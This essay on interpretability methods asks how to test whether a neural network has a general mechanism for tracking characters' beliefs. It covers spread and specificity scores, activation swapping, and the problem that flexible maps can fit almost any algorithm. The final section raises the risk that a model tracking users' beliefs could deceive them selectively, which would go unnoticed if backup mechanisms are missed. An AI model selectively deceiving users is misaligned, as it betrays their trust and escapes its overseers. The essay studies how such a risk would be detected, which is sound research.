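The experimenter retrains the network on five of Tom's stories, rewarding the answers that would be right if Tom always knew where things were. If a single persistence mechanism produced all the belief answers and the training altered it, the network should now treat every character as all-knowing.

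Retraining can hide a general mechanism or create one that wasn't there before. The network might keep its general mechanism and learn that Tom is an exception, so little else would change. Or a network with a hundred separate associations might learn a new general rule, "answer with the current place", and all its answers would change although they had no common cause before. Retraining on five characters instead of one would make the network less likely to learn exceptions. Training only the weights of the suspected mechanism would make it harder for the network to build a new one elsewhere.

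Some studies retrain models and then test whether the training transfers to other questions about belief. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trains models on questions about what one person believes and tests them on what one person believes about another's beliefs. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a negative result for small models trained by reinforcement learning. Transfer would show that a model had learned something general, but not that it had used a general mechanism before retraining.

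The part of the test that changes the subject matter is the hardest for a network to pass by accident. Suppose Ana hears that a meeting is at three, and her colleagues move it to four while she is on a flight. A network with a general persistence mechanism should answer that Ana still expects it at three, provided that its earlier layers classify her story as one about a missed change. But the network might get this right using a separate mechanism for meetings, so the experimenter has to disable the part found in the keys example and check that the answer about Ana changes too.

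### Scoring the result

The experimenter needs one score for how many of the target answers change and another for how many of the rest stay the same:

spread = target answers that change / all target answers

specificity = other answers that stay the same / all other answers.

Suppose a researcher disables what she thinks is the persistence mechanism in four networks. The target questions are the hundred about beliefs, and the other two hundred are about actions and facts.

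| Network | Belief answers changed | Other answers changed | Spread | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 of 100 | 6 of 200 | 96% | 97% |
| B | 3 of 100 | 1 of 200 | 3% | 99.5% |
| C | 98 of 100 | 150 of 200 | 98% | 25% |
| D | 60 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 60% | 90% |

Only Network A gives good evidence of a persistence mechanism. Network B has the highest specificity because the intervention did almost nothing. Network C has the highest spread because the intervention damaged nearly everything. Wu and colleagues' experiments with sensitive weights caused similar but less severe damage.

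Network D is harder to interpret, but the ten-by-ten design helps. If the 60 changed answers are the answers to every question about six of the characters, the network probably uses a different mechanism for the other four. If the changed answers are scattered across characters and objects, the network may use one mechanism with a partial backup.

Specificity also depends on which other questions the experimenter asks. If she added 1,800 arithmetic problems and the damage to Network C changed none of the answers, the measured specificity would rise from 25% to 92.5%. The most informative questions closely resemble the targets, such as questions about stories in which Tom watches the move, or about an out-of-date photograph.

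### Why there is no pass mark

Taken literally, Davies's criterion requires a spread of 100%, because the common factor has to mediate every transition that falls under the principle. Hardly any trained network would meet that standard. If we relax it, his argument gives no reason to choose 95% over 80%. He wanted to distinguish two ways of organising causes, but a real network can fall between them.

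Measurements of real networks show how much a cut-off can matter. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that carries the information a task needs. A set counted if interchange interventions on it succeeded at a rate above some threshold. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. With a threshold of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

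On a task about who gives something to whom, small language models that differed only in their random training seed needed either two or three attention heads at a threshold of 95%. In one model, the number went from two to three and back again during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same. It would be odd if the model had gained or lost a piece of knowledge each time the number changed.

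Results near a threshold also take more interventions to confirm. He and colleagues found that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so a set that beats the threshold by one percentage point takes roughly a hundred times as many interventions to confirm as one that beats it by ten. It is better to report spread and specificity, with their uncertainty, than to announce that a network has passed.

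### Parts that matter for the wrong reason

Even Network A's scores could come from a part that carries no information about belief. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a 600-million-weight model that answered ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to new ones about capitals.

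When Yavuz replaced these units' activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so although the model needed them to answer, they couldn't have determined which capital it chose. By the usual standards, these units would still look like a mechanism for recalling capitals.

The experimenter should therefore replace activations as well as remove them. If the suspected mechanism carries the information that Tom missed the move, copying in its activations from a story in which he watched should change the model's prediction of where he will look, from the bowl to the drawer. Copying them from another story in which someone missed a move should leave the prediction unchanged.

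### A map that can find any algorithm

To make these replacements, she has to decide where in the activations to look for "Tom missed the move". The information may be spread over many units, so researchers usually search for a map that rearranges the activations and puts each variable of the proposed algorithm in its own slot. If φ is the map, *h*ₒ the original activations and *h*꜀ those from the other story, the new activations are

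*h* = φ⁻¹(*P* φ(*h*꜀) + (*I* − *P*) φ(*h*ₒ)),

where *P* selects the slot. If φ only rotates the activations, this amounts to copying their component in a few directions, as Prakash and colleagues did with the restaurant stories. But φ could also be a far more complicated function, as long as it has an inverse.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on φ, one can match almost any network perfectly to almost any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

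- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer could produce any of the outputs, given suitable activations;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, even if the network never computes what Tom believes. Tom's story produces a unique set of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the story from them, compute that Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl, and store "bowl" in a slot. If the experimenter replaces "bowl" with "shelf", the inverse map can supply activations that make the later layers answer "shelf".

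This removes the contrast the worked test relies on. If the network with a hundred associations meets the five assumptions, some map will match it perfectly to an algorithm with one step for each principle.

The result also matters in practice, because computers can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated map, they matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The map must therefore have supplied the missing ability. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes the model answers correctly.

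Rotations did much worse on models with random weights and came close to a perfect match only on fully trained ones. Any test for theory of mind should also compare trained and untrained networks. If an untrained copy matches a theory of belief as well as the trained network does, the match is no evidence that the trained network represents the theory.

### Several explanations of one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR (one input or the other, but not both). In it they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed.

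They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to every unit, and found an average of more than 500 consistent explanations per circuit. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' internal variables under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways between them.

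The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This is some reason to hope that language models, which do many things at once, are more constrained. It is also a reason to test several principles about belief together.

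The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits with the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found alternative circuits but concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable. Alternatives that behave differently are less of a problem, because further experiments can distinguish them.

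Yavuz found alternatives on a smaller scale in three models that answered riddles such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 units from a simpler question usually changed the preferred answer from the villain, Scar, to the hero, Simba. In 17 of the 28 riddles where this kind of change worked, two non-overlapping groups of units could each produce it alone. These alternatives seemed more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after looking at some of the data.

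This revives Quine's challenge to say which of several equivalent sets of rules guides a speaker. Davies answered it by looking at the causes of behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues had complete access to the causes inside their networks, and several algorithms still fitted the networks by researchers' usual standards.

An experimenter should compare an algorithm that has one persistence step for all the characters with one that has a separate step for each, because that difference matters for tacit knowledge. Some other differences between algorithms don't. For example, Noor, the barista who may have missed the switch from oat milk to almond milk, accepts a statement about the pitcher if it matches what she last saw. One algorithm could check whether she saw the switch and the statement mentions almond milk, or she missed it and the statement mentions oat milk. Another could check for a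 mismatch between what she last saw and what the statement describes, then reverse the result. Either algorithm could use the same mechanism for Noor and everyone else.

### Which maps to allow

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a useful comparison of how networks work must restrict the permitted maps. Otherwise, saying that networks work in the same way means only that they give the same answers.

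The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. One argument for it is that units compute weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network stores the relevant information this way, but they couldn't justify the restriction in general. Linear maps can miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. They knew of no non-linear variable with a demonstrated causal role in a large language model trained on ordinary text, though that may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

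Another approach is to allow more complicated maps but report how complicated a map each match needs. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. A theory of belief has some support if it fits a trained model through a simple map but fits an untrained one only through a very complicated map. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers who study probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

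Preferring the smallest circuit has a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues ask why a completely different explanation should be dismissed for having one extra unit, and in their experiments, size didn't single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

Geiger and colleagues connect these problems with an older one. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on a simple account of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because one can always match the object's states to the program's. Philosophers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a flexible map can meet that requirement too.

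Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm that some map matches to it, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. For example, a circuit might take two pairs of symbols and report whether both pairs match or neither does. It could check the first pair, then compute the final answer from all four symbols in one step, without checking the second pair by itself. An observer could still work out whether the second pair matches from the first check and the final answer, and call that a variable of the circuit. But to set this variable, she would have to rewire part of the circuit rather than just change a value.

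On their view, a good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs and after further learning. If a child judges whether pairs of shapes and faces match by comparing each pair, she should be able to do the same with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. In a version of this test, Sutter and colleagues fitted one of the complicated maps to sentences with some names and tried it on sentences with other names, and its accuracy was low.

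Requiring the map to work on new cases without refitting is the most promising restriction for theory of mind, because principles about belief are supposed to cover new people and new situations. The experimenter should fit her map on some of the stories about keys, then test it on new characters and on rescheduled meetings. A map that only recognised individual stories would fail this test. Success with new names alone would be weak evidence, since the rest of the wording might stay the same. Sutter and colleagues' maps did work on new examples that resembled the ones they were fitted to.

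### Two ways to be wrong

An experimenter who credits a model with a theory it doesn't have will expect too much of it in new situations. Suppose an assistant does well on stories about moved objects, so a company lets it write to patients about changes to their treatment. If the assistant handles these stories with a narrow mechanism, it may write as if a patient knows about a change nobody has told her about, and she could be harmed as a result.

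Missing a theory that a model does have can also do harm. A developer might conclude that a model can't keep track of what its users believe, and so can't deceive them selectively. If the model does have a general mechanism for tracking beliefs, the developer will have dismissed a real risk. This mistake is easy to make when a mechanism is spread over many layers or has backups. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which other attention heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones, and in which later layers compensated for damage to earlier ones.

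Suppose three layers each contain a complete copy of the persistence mechanism, and any one copy is enough. The experimenter then has to disable all three at once. A model with 80 layers has 82,160 sets of three, so testing every set is unlikely to be practical. She needs some other clue about where to look, such as a probe that can decode the same information in several places.

A mechanism's presence is therefore easier to prove than its absence. Finding one set of components that works is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but ruling one out requires excluding every possible set. He et al. did this on a small scale, showing that no single attention head or pair of heads among the 144 in one small model was enough for its task. For a large model, researchers can usually report only that they disabled particular components and saw no common effect.

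How strict the test should be depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone who wants to rely on an assistant's grasp of what patients know should require high spread and specificity in situations like the ones it will face, but for ruling out selective deception, even Network D's scores should be taken seriously.
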